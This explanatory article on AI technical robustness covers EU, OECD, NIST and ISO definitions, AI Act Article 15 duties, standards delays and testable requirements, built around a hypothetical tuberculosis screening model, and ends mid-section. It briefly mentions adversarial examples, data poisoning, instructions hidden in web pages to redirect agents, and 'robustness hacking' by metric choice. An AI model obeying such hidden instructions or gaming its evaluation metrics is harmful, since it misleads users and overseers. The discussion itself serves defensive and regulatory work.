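# Technical robustness measures for AI systems: explainability, safety and failsafes built into development

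## What technical robustness means and which measures count

Technical robustness is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep its performance within stated limits when its inputs, components or surroundings change. Laws, standards and ethical guidelines usually add that a system that can no longer perform should stop or hand over control without causing serious harm. Engineers pursue both aims by training models on damaged or unusual inputs, testing them under worse conditions than they expect in use, examining which input features affect the output, monitoring the running system, and arranging for a simpler procedure or a person to take over when the AI component becomes unreliable.

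The idea is older than AI. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, records a 2010 definition that calls a component robust if it functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. In ordinary software, a programmer can achieve much of this by writing a check for each kind of bad input. This is only partly possible in machine learning, because nobody writes the rule that turns inputs into outputs, so nobody can read the rule to see where it will fail. NIST's *Measure*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that AI has failure modes that traditional software lacks and that it depends on its training data.

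### Models, systems and data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. That standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

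A model is one part of an AI system. It is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer changes step by step during training until the function's outputs on many examples are close to the correct answers. The system also includes the sensors that supply the model's inputs, the software around it, the interfaces and the people who operate it. A model can make an error without causing harm if someone in the system catches it. The system can also fail when the model is right, for example if the model scores an X-ray correctly but the software files the score under another patient's name.

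Developers divide their data into three sets before they start. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers models made of many simple processing elements joined by weighted links. In its terms, developers fit a model to the training data, compare candidate models on the validation data, and use the test data to estimate the chosen model's error on new inputs. The report also uses "validation" in an older engineering sense, to mean confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of its intended use. A model can do well on validation data and still fail validation in the engineering sense, for instance because nobody collected data from the places where people will use it.

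A hypothetical tuberculosis screening system, with made-up figures, illustrates these terms. A health service uses it in small clinics with no radiologist on site. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, software converts the image to a standard format, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a fixed threshold, the screen shows a flag and a nurse collects a sputum sample for a laboratory test. Patients without a flag go home. The developers trained the model on 60,000 chest X-rays from three large city hospitals. On test images from the same hospitals, it flags 90% of the people who have tuberculosis (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity).

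The clinics screen 10,000 people a year, of whom 200 have tuberculosis. If the hospital figures hold there, the system flags 180 of the 200, misses 20, and sends 980 people without the disease for a laboratory test. But the clinics use portable X-ray machines, whose images have less contrast. Suppose sensitivity on these images drops to 75% while specificity stays the same. The system then misses 50 people a year, although no component has broken and no error message appears. Even the share of patients it classifies correctly only falls from 90% to 89.7%, because 98% of the people screened don't have tuberculosis.

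Engineers call such a difference between training data and data in use a distribution shift. It can be present on the first day, as with the portable machines, or build up over years as patients and equipment change.

### Accidental and deliberate disturbance

The portable machines are an accidental disturbance, since nobody chose them to make the model fail. Other examples are a patient who moves during the exposure, an ageing detector, a software update that compresses images more strongly, and a growing share of patients with HIV, in whom tuberculosis often looks different on an X-ray.

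Other disturbances are deliberate. An attacker can alter the pixels of an image, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model's output is wrong. The altered image is called an adversarial example. An attacker with access to the training data can tamper with it to corrupt the resulting model, which is called data poisoning. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists both as common security concerns, along with the theft of models and training data. If a visa requires a clear X-ray, someone might well have a motive to attack the screening system.

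A low error rate on randomly chosen X-rays is good evidence of how well a model handles accidental disturbances, but hardly any evidence of how well it handles deliberate ones. Suppose one image in a million carries, by chance, a pattern that makes the model miss an obvious case. At 10,000 patients a year, the clinics would see that pattern about once a century, but an attacker who knows the pattern could add it to every image.

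The same division between accidental and deliberate disturbances applies to language models, which generate text, and to agents, which use a language model to take actions such as browsing websites or sending email. For example, a user may ask a question in a language that was rare in the training data, or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page to redirect an agent. Standards bodies are still working out the vocabulary for agents. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

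### The European expert group's four parts

European policy documents use "technical robustness" more broadly than the definition above. The broader sense goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave trustworthy AI two components, an ethical purpose and technical robustness. The draft included technical robustness on the grounds that good intentions do not prevent harm if developers have not mastered the technology. It still listed robustness and safety separately among its ten requirements.

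The draft drew more than 500 comments. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), requires AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. The draft had included lawfulness under ethical purpose, but the final text made it a separate condition. Robustness is social as well as technical, since a system that works as designed can still cause harm where people use it. The final text also reduced the ten requirements to seven and merged robustness and safety into one, "technical robustness and safety". The other six are human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

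The requirements rest on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group linked technical robustness to the prevention of harm. Developers should anticipate risks, and systems should behave as intended and cause little unintended harm. Explicability means that people can understand what a system is for, what it can do and, as far as possible, how it reached a decision. The group linked explicability to transparency, so it did not list explanations among the parts of technical robustness.

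PANELFIT's *Checklist*, which a European research project adapted from the group's assessment list, gives a good idea of what each of those four parts involves in practice.

The heading "resilience to attack and security" covers corrupted data, physical infrastructure and cyberattacks. It also includes a checklist item on how the system behaves in unexpected situations, so it does not sharply separate attacks from accidental disturbances.

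A fallback plan sets out what happens when the AI component should not decide. The checklist includes two forms: a technical switch to another procedure, and a request for a human operator before the system proceeds. It also calls for thresholds that trigger the plan and for testing the plan. In the screening clinics, the software might measure an X-ray's contrast and, if it is below a set value, withhold the score and send the image to a radiologist at a distant hospital. General safety, under the same heading, covers foreseeable misuse and the likely effects of wrong results or an outage.

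Accuracy is a less obvious item on the list, because a system can be accurate under ordinary conditions and fragile under all others. The checklist begins with the level and definition of accuracy that the use requires, and the harm a wrong prediction would cause. The choice of definition is decisive for tuberculosis, because a program that cleared every patient without looking at the image would be right 98% of the time but miss all 200 cases.

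Reliability means the system works properly across a range of inputs and situations, which is close to robustness in the narrow sense. Reproducibility means it behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. The X-ray model gives the same image the same score every time unless its developers built in randomness. The output of many language models is partly random, so a single successful answer is weak evidence, and testers have to ask the same question many times.

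The expert group tried out its assessment list with volunteers in the second half of 2019 and published a final version for self-assessment in July 2020. The list is useful for finding gaps but weak as a standard of adequacy, because a developer can truthfully tick the item on a "sufficient" fallback plan without ever having stated how many missed cases would make the plan insufficient. The experts had warned in their draft that trustworthy AI is not a matter of ticking boxes.

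### How other norms draw the list

Under the OECD's principle 1.4, which combines robustness, security and safety, AI systems should function appropriately throughout their lifecycle, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. A 2024 revision added the part closest to a failsafe, which is that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or exhibits undesired behaviour. The nurse can override the screening system only if the clinic's rules allow her to order a laboratory test for a patient the system has not flagged. Repair requires developers who still have the training data and can release a corrected version. Safe decommissioning requires another way of finding tuberculosis on the day the system is switched off.

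The same revision moved traceability and risk management from the robustness principle to the accountability principle. The work stays the same under either one. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, notes that a record of the risk decisions at each phase also serves transparency and accountability.

In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides the European group's single requirement into three characteristics. Robustness falls under "valid and reliable", and NIST defines it as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses. A robust system should also limit potential harm to people in unexpected settings. Shutdown and human intervention fall under "safe", while resistance to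 attack and the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully" fall under "secure and resilient". NIST also warns that improving accuracy may reduce robustness, and vice versa. A revision of the framework is in progress, but the changes that the White House requested in July 2025 concern references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and do not affect these characteristics. NIST's April 2026 concept note for critical infrastructure gives more concrete examples, such as plant monitoring systems that operators harden against adversarial input and watch for changes outside the conditions they have verified.

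The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give the most demanding definition of robustness, the ability to maintain the level of performance "under any circumstances", including hardware failure. No system can do that, and the assessment procedure in the same report is narrower, since it begins by stating which robustness goals the system has to reach. "Performance" is also ambiguous. Software engineers usually mean speed by it, while AI developers mean how often the output is correct, according to arc42, a reference site on software quality.

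A draft standard in the same series separates robustness from stability, which ISO/IEC define as output that stays the same under specified changes to the input (perturbations), such as a 20% loss of contrast. Stability is easier to test because testers only have to compare outputs before and after the change and don't need to know the correct answers. It is also easier for a useless system to achieve, since a program that clears every patient is perfectly stable.

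The documents also differ on whether reliability is part of robustness or the reverse. The European experts treat reliability as part of technical robustness, while ISO/IEC (2023) cite a quality model for AI in which robustness is part of reliability, and NIST's arrangement is similar. An auditor who compares two reports by their headings can easily conclude that a measure is missing when it is in another chapter. The EU AI Act is binding but does not settle the matter, because it leaves both the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it underspecified, as Prunkl, Bäck and Kononova (2025) argue.

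The table shows the headings under which four documents place five kinds of measure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces an ISO/IEC report for engineers of safety-related equipment, is the closest of the four to a catalogue of mechanisms.

| Measure | European Commission | OECD | NIST | Bureau of Indian Standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
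| Keeping performance when conditions change | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable | Risk factor (changing environment); robust learning as a remedy |
| Resisting attack | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Secure and resilient | Risk factor (malicious inputs) |
| Fallback or graceful degradation | Technical robustness and safety | Not named | Secure and resilient | Switching mechanisms; redundancy |
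| Override or shutdown | Human agency and oversight | Robustness, security and safety | Safe | Supervision that holds the system within safe limits |
| Explainability | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Risk factor; also part of verification |

### Why explainability counts in practice

An explanation here is an account, written for a stated audience, of which inputs or internal features produced an output. Three of the four documents in the table separate explanation from robustness because of the audience it is meant for. Under the OECD principle, people affected by a decision should receive, where feasible and useful, plain information about the factors and logic behind an output so that they can understand and challenge it. A patient, for example, can have a claim to this information even if the system never fails.

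Engineers have a different use for explanations. NIST says explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and the functional-safety report treats a lack of explainability as a risk factor in its own right. The underlying problem is that a test score shows how often a model was right but not why. A model that is right for a reason peculiar to its training data will fail where that reason no longer holds.

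Suppose most of the tuberculosis images in the invented training set came from one of the three hospitals, whose X-ray machine prints a small letter in the corner of each image. The letter then predicts tuberculosis, and part of the model's 90% sensitivity can come from detecting it. Test images from the same hospitals contain the same letter, so the test cannot reveal the fault. A heat map, which colours the regions of an image that raised the score, might show a bright spot in the corner, where there is no lung. The developers would then learn, before the first clinic opened, that the model would not reach 90% sensitivity there.

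The heat map alone doesn't make the model more robust; someone still has to crop the corners, retrain the model and test it again on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. A model with a clean heat map can still rely on the wrong clue. If it depends on the contrast typical of one hospital's machine, that clue is spread over the whole image, including the lungs, so the map will look much as a doctor would expect.

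## Finding the legal duties that apply

In the European Union, the duty to make an AI system robust comes mainly from Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and fewer to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If the developers of the tuberculosis screening system sell it to a health service in an EU country, they are the provider and the health service is the deployer.

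The Act requires robustness only of high-risk systems, so developers first have to find out whether their system is high-risk. Its classification also determines when their duties begin.

### Regulated products and listed uses

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and if product law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Annex I lists the product laws, which cover toys, lifts and medical devices, among others.

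The screening system meets both conditions. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs a diagnosis is itself a medical device, in class IIa or higher. Devices in those classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

For AI inside another product, the duties depend on whether it is a "safety component", a term that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tightened. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends unrelated to safety does not count. Because the failure test does not depend on the purpose the provider chooses, door software that a lift maker describes as an efficiency aid is still a safety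 component if a malfunction could injure passengers.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency care, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares a file for a human decision, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that judges a listed system not to be high-risk must document that judgement before the system goes on the market.

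The same X-ray model can fall under both headings. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess the health risk of people who want to enter a country. An immigration authority that screened visa applicants with the model would therefore be using an Annex III system that is also a medical device. Since July 2026, the Act has required such a system to go through the assessment procedure set by its product law.

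### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement covers the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. A system that is both a medical device and an Annex III system apparently has to meet the earlier date, because that date applies to all Annex III systems.

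Accounts of the amendment give different adoption dates because the European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. It consists mostly of replacement clauses, so an engineer will find it easier to work from a marked-up text such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

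Medical devices will have to meet both the AI Act and the medical device rules. Products listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I must meet the Act directly. For products in Section B, legislators write the AI requirements into the product's own law. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, although the Commission had proposed moving them too in a separate revision of the medical device rules in December 2025. The amendment allows the Commission to limit individual duties where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so the developers of the screening system do not yet know exactly which duties they will have a year after that date.

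Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law on the system's robustness. Even without the AI Act, it requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use, and to reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. The extra cases the system misses on portable X-ray machines are hard to reconcile with that duty.

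Older systems get further relief. If the first unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market before the starting date, the new duties do not apply to that unit or to later identical ones until the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If the developers sell their first copy in July 2028, a state health service will have a compliant system two years later, but a private clinic may never have one. Retraining the model on portable images could count as a significant change and make all the new duties apply immediately. The exemption thus gives providers a reason not to fix a weakness, although medical device law still requires them to act on safety problems.

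### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The central provision is short, and the European Commission's *Article 15*, a page of its help desk for the Act, reproduces it in full.

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". They note that machine learning researchers often measure how much a model's performance varies over time, and that low variance could count as consistency. The developers also need to set a minimum level of performance, because a model that finds only 75% of tuberculosis cases every month is still consistent.

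Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act itself sets no test or numerical threshold that a system must meet.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metric, which also affects how robust the system appears, because researchers usually measure robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary test data and on altered data. For example, the screening system looks robust on portable X-ray machines when measured by the share of patients it classifies correctly, but not when measured by its sensitivity. Nolte and colleagues call for research into "robustness hacking", which means choosing a metric that makes a system look good.

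Paragraph 4 sets out the robustness duty itself. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, especially those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take organisational as well as technical measures, so training radiographers to repeat a blurred exposure can count alongside a better model. The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require them.

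The same paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to prevent or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operation. Suppose the developers updated the X-ray model every year with data from the clinics and recorded everyone without a positive laboratory test as healthy. Only flagged patients get that test, so the 50 people whom the model missed would enter the training data as healthy, and the model would learn to miss more people like them. Models that do not learn after sale can also change their surroundings and lose accuracy as a result. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to address this under the general duty in paragraph 1.

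Paragraph 5 requires systems to be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples, tampering with pre-trained components, and attacks that extract confidential information. The list ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest limiting the term to flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI.

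### How much robustness is enough

Article 15 separates accidents from attacks more strictly than engineers do. Nolte and colleagues read "robustness" in the Act as covering unintended causes and "cybersecurity" as covering deliberate ones. On this reading, the law treats a model's resistance to adversarial examples, which researchers call adversarial robustness, as cybersecurity. An engineer who searches the Act only for "robustness" will therefore miss the duties that cover attacks. The expert group's 2019 guidelines had put resistance to attack under technical robustness, and the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act was the first official document to separate the two.

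The division also fits badly with other EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 includes accidental events in its definition of cyber threats, yet a certificate under it can serve as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act. The July 2026 amendment added a similar link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not those on robustness or accuracy. The screening system cannot use this link because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

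The required level is harder to determine. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its application to robustness, so the appropriate level is the highest possible. For attacks, the Act only requires systems to be "resilient", with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the law is stricter about accidents because providers have more control over them.

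That explanation is only partly convincing. The developers control which X-rays they train on, but they can't control a clinic's choice of X-ray machine any more than they can control a hacker. The requirement to be "as resilient as possible" cannot be absolute, because a provider could always collect more images. Other articles of the Act soften it by taking account of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and by accepting some residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen measures. In practice, the developers need a record of the measures they considered and a good reason for each one they rejected. For example, avoiding a delay to the release is a weak reason for leaving out portable images if competitors routinely train on them.

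The duties apply to systems, but most research studies models. Research on making an image classifier withstand noise does not cover the software that files the results. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results to assess the whole system, though they warn that technical solutions can depend on each other. In the screening system, the loss of sensitivity appears only when someone tests the model and the portable X-ray machine together.

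### Risk management, instructions and human oversight

Three other articles set out much of what Article 15 requires in practice. Article 9 requires a risk management system, which the provider must run repeatedly throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and update the estimates with data from the AI system in operation. It must then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and inform and train users about the rest. The provider therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when a design change was feasible.

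Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a numerical target. The developers of the screening system could not test it on portable images, get 75%, and then set 75% as the target. Companies that already have a risk process under medical device law may add these steps to it.

Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that may change it. For the screening system, this would include the lower sensitivity on low-contrast images. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people and what information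 it offers to explain its output. The Act does not prescribe a heat map or any other technique, so a clear table of error rates may be enough if it lets the health service interpret a score.

Article 14 requires the provider to build in human oversight measures where technically feasible, or to identify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

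Whether a state is safe depends on how the system is used. In the screening clinics, halting the system is safe only if the clinics have another way to read the X-rays. So although Article 15 leaves backup plans optional, Article 14 can make one necessary.

### The state of the standards

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission checks them before citing them in the Official Journal. Using a cited standard is voluntary, but a system that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, authorities then have the burden of disproving compliance. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, with separate specifications for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

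The original deadline was 30 April 2025. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and the Official Journal now cites it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the Commission's implementing decision took effect on 14 October 2026, three months after the standard's adoption.

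Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to control its own work, such as those for approving design changes and passing complaints to engineers. A company can fully follow EN 18286, the standard for these systems, and still sell a fragile model, so the presumption of conformity does not extend to the robustness requirements in Article 15.

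The robustness standard is much further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the main European AI standards in July 2026 and included no robustness part. DIN, the German standards body, registered one as a separate project with a start date of 4 August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*). The cybersecurity standard is further along, and iTeh Standards offers a Slovenian edition of the draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), dated July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final.

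| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun, August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 |
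| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |

The robustness standard must be finished within 16 months of the project's start to be ready when the duties for Annex III systems begin, and within two years for those for medical devices. Given how late EN 18286 was, providers of Annex III systems would be unwise to count on having the standard in time. They can use international documents in the meantime, such as the ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks, but those give no presumption of compliance unless a cited European standard adopts them. The Commission can also issue common specifications if standards fail to arrive, and these have the same legal effect as cited standards.

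The delay also prevents some manufacturers from assessing their own products. Certain product laws allow self-assessment if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the July 2026 amendment allows it only if the standards or common specifications also cover every technical requirement of the AI Act. Without a standard or common specification for robustness, the manufacturer has to use a notified body.

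Because so much depends on the standards, it matters who writes them and how openly. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The dispute over postponement

The EU justified the new dates by pointing to missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. In the recitals, the part of a regulation that gives its reasons, it argued that applying the duties on schedule would have raised costs significantly and risked the duties not being applied effectively. A company that had guessed at the meaning of "appropriate" in 2026 might have had to repeat its tests once a standard appeared, and companies in different countries might have guessed differently.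 Banks, whose credit-scoring systems fall under Annex III, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Critics of the postponement want different things. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU gained time without fixing the law. One can also object, from the opposite side, that the delay harms the people on whom companies use these systems. Suppose Article 15 would have led the developers of the screening system to test on portable machines, and nothing in medical device law had done so. One more year at 75% sensitivity instead of 90% then means 30 more missed cases. The later starting date also lets more systems qualify for the exemption for older systems, which adds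 to the harm.

Providers need a standard before they can begin some duties. They cannot know in advance, for instance, which adversarial attacks an assessor will expect a model to withstand. But they do not need a standard to test an X-ray model on the machines that clinics use. The case for postponement is therefore stronger for the formal assessment than for basic testing. The EU could have separated the two, for example by requiring providers to publish test results from 2026 and to obtain certificates later.

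The new dates also do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. The Commission originally proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around these, but in 2027 they may again find that the standards are not ready.

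### Explanations for engineers and for affected people

Article 13 covers explanations for the deployer. Engineers need more technical ones, such as heat maps. A person who receives an unfavourable decision needs to know the reason for it and whether they can challenge it. Their rights come from two other provisions.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. A visa applicant whom an immigration authority turned away after an X-ray could therefore invoke the right, but a patient in the screening clinics could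 not, although the same model read both images.

The starting date of this right is uncertain. The July 2026 amendment postponed parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right depends on a category of high-risk systems whose classification rules do not apply until December 2027.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies more broadly. Under its Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles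 actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computing step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

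The screening system may be making fully automated decisions even though a nurse works with it. In an earlier credit-scoring case, C-634/21, the court held that a score can itself be the decision if others draw strongly on it. Patients without a flag go home, and nobody else looks at their X-rays. A patient whose tuberculosis the system missed would therefore have a good argument that the score was the decision.

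It is less clear what explanation would be useful to this patient. A customer can check and act on "With a higher income you would have received the contract", but "With more opacity in the upper left lung you would have received a flag", though accurate, is of little help to most people. The patient would learn more from being told that the system misses one case in four on portable machines and that a laboratory test is available on request. Those facts don't explain the individual score and wouldn't help an engineer find the fault, so the developers have to plan for two kinds of explanation from the start.

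### General-purpose models and the American approach

The Act regulates large language models under separate rules, as general-purpose AI models, and places its heaviest duties on those with systemic risk. It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendment did not postpone them.

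Article 55 has no counterpart to the robustness duty in Article 15, so the law does not expressly require a language model to maintain its performance when users write in a rare language or make spelling mistakes. Nolte and colleagues, who point out this gap, suspect it arose because general-purpose models entered the political negotiations late. The duty does apply when someone builds a high-risk system on such a model. A company that uses a language model to sort job applications is the provider of an Annex III system and must meet Article 15 for the whole system, usually without access to the model's training data. The Act requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access it will give. Likewise, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that books business trips normally is not.

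The United States has no general law comparable to the AI Act. Some products face binding rules. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would regulate the screening system as a medical device. For most other systems, companies can choose whether to follow the NIST framework. The largest developers also made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026.

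Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Under this schedule, the American auditors would start work well before Europe's robustness requirements apply. But the accord binds only the companies that signed it, so a small firm selling an X-ray classifier or a recruitment tool has no duties under it.

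## Turning a duty into a requirement that can be tested

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which an engineer cannot test as written. A testable requirement specifies a measure of performance, the conditions in which it applies, a numerical threshold, and the amount of evidence needed to show that the threshold has been met. Someone has to choose each of these before testing begins.

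### Robustness of what, and to what

One common definition calls a model robust when small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) considers this too abstract to use because it does not specify which changes are small and which outputs matter. The paper asks providers to state the "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and the "robustness to what", meaning the perturbations the system has to withstand.

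The choice of performance measure depends on which error does more harm. In tuberculosis screening, a patient whose case is missed can die and infect other people, while a false flag leads to an unnecessary laboratory test, so the developers of the X-ray system should prioritize sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, also favors sensitivity over the area under the curve (AUC), which many studies report. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It depends only on the order of the scores. If portable machines lowered every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but many sick patients would drop below the clinics' fixed threshold and go home. A system that flags everyone has a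 sensitivity of 100%, so the requirement must also include a number for specificity.

To choose the perturbations, Tamponi and colleagues look at the use case, the data and the model. From the use case, the developers know that the clinics have portable machines and no radiologist. If an immigration authority used the same model for visas, the developers would also need to expect applicants who tamper with images. The type of data determines the form a perturbation takes, such as noise and blur in images, or typing errors and substituted words in text. The model matters because some architectures tolerate a given perturbation much better than others.

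Studies of similar products can suggest further perturbations. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* covers commercial X-ray software used in South Africa and Lesotho. The software's results varied between X-ray machines and were worse for older people and people who had previously had tuberculosis. The best score threshold changed between software versions, so a routine update can also be a perturbation.

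Testers can easily choose perturbations that are convenient to generate but rare in use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that test data for medical language models do not always match routine clinical data in structure and completeness. A hospital could show that its language model withstands randomly swapped letters and still know little about how the model handles an incomplete patient record. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* recommends writing the priorities for each task into a specification before testing starts.

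For the screening clinics, the specification might read: "On X-rays from the portable machines the clinics use, the system flags at least *x*% of adults with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and clears at least *y*% of adults without it."

### Two medical classifiers, two kinds of test

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate their method with two published image classifiers designed to detect disease. Both are convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, but their developers tested them in completely different ways.

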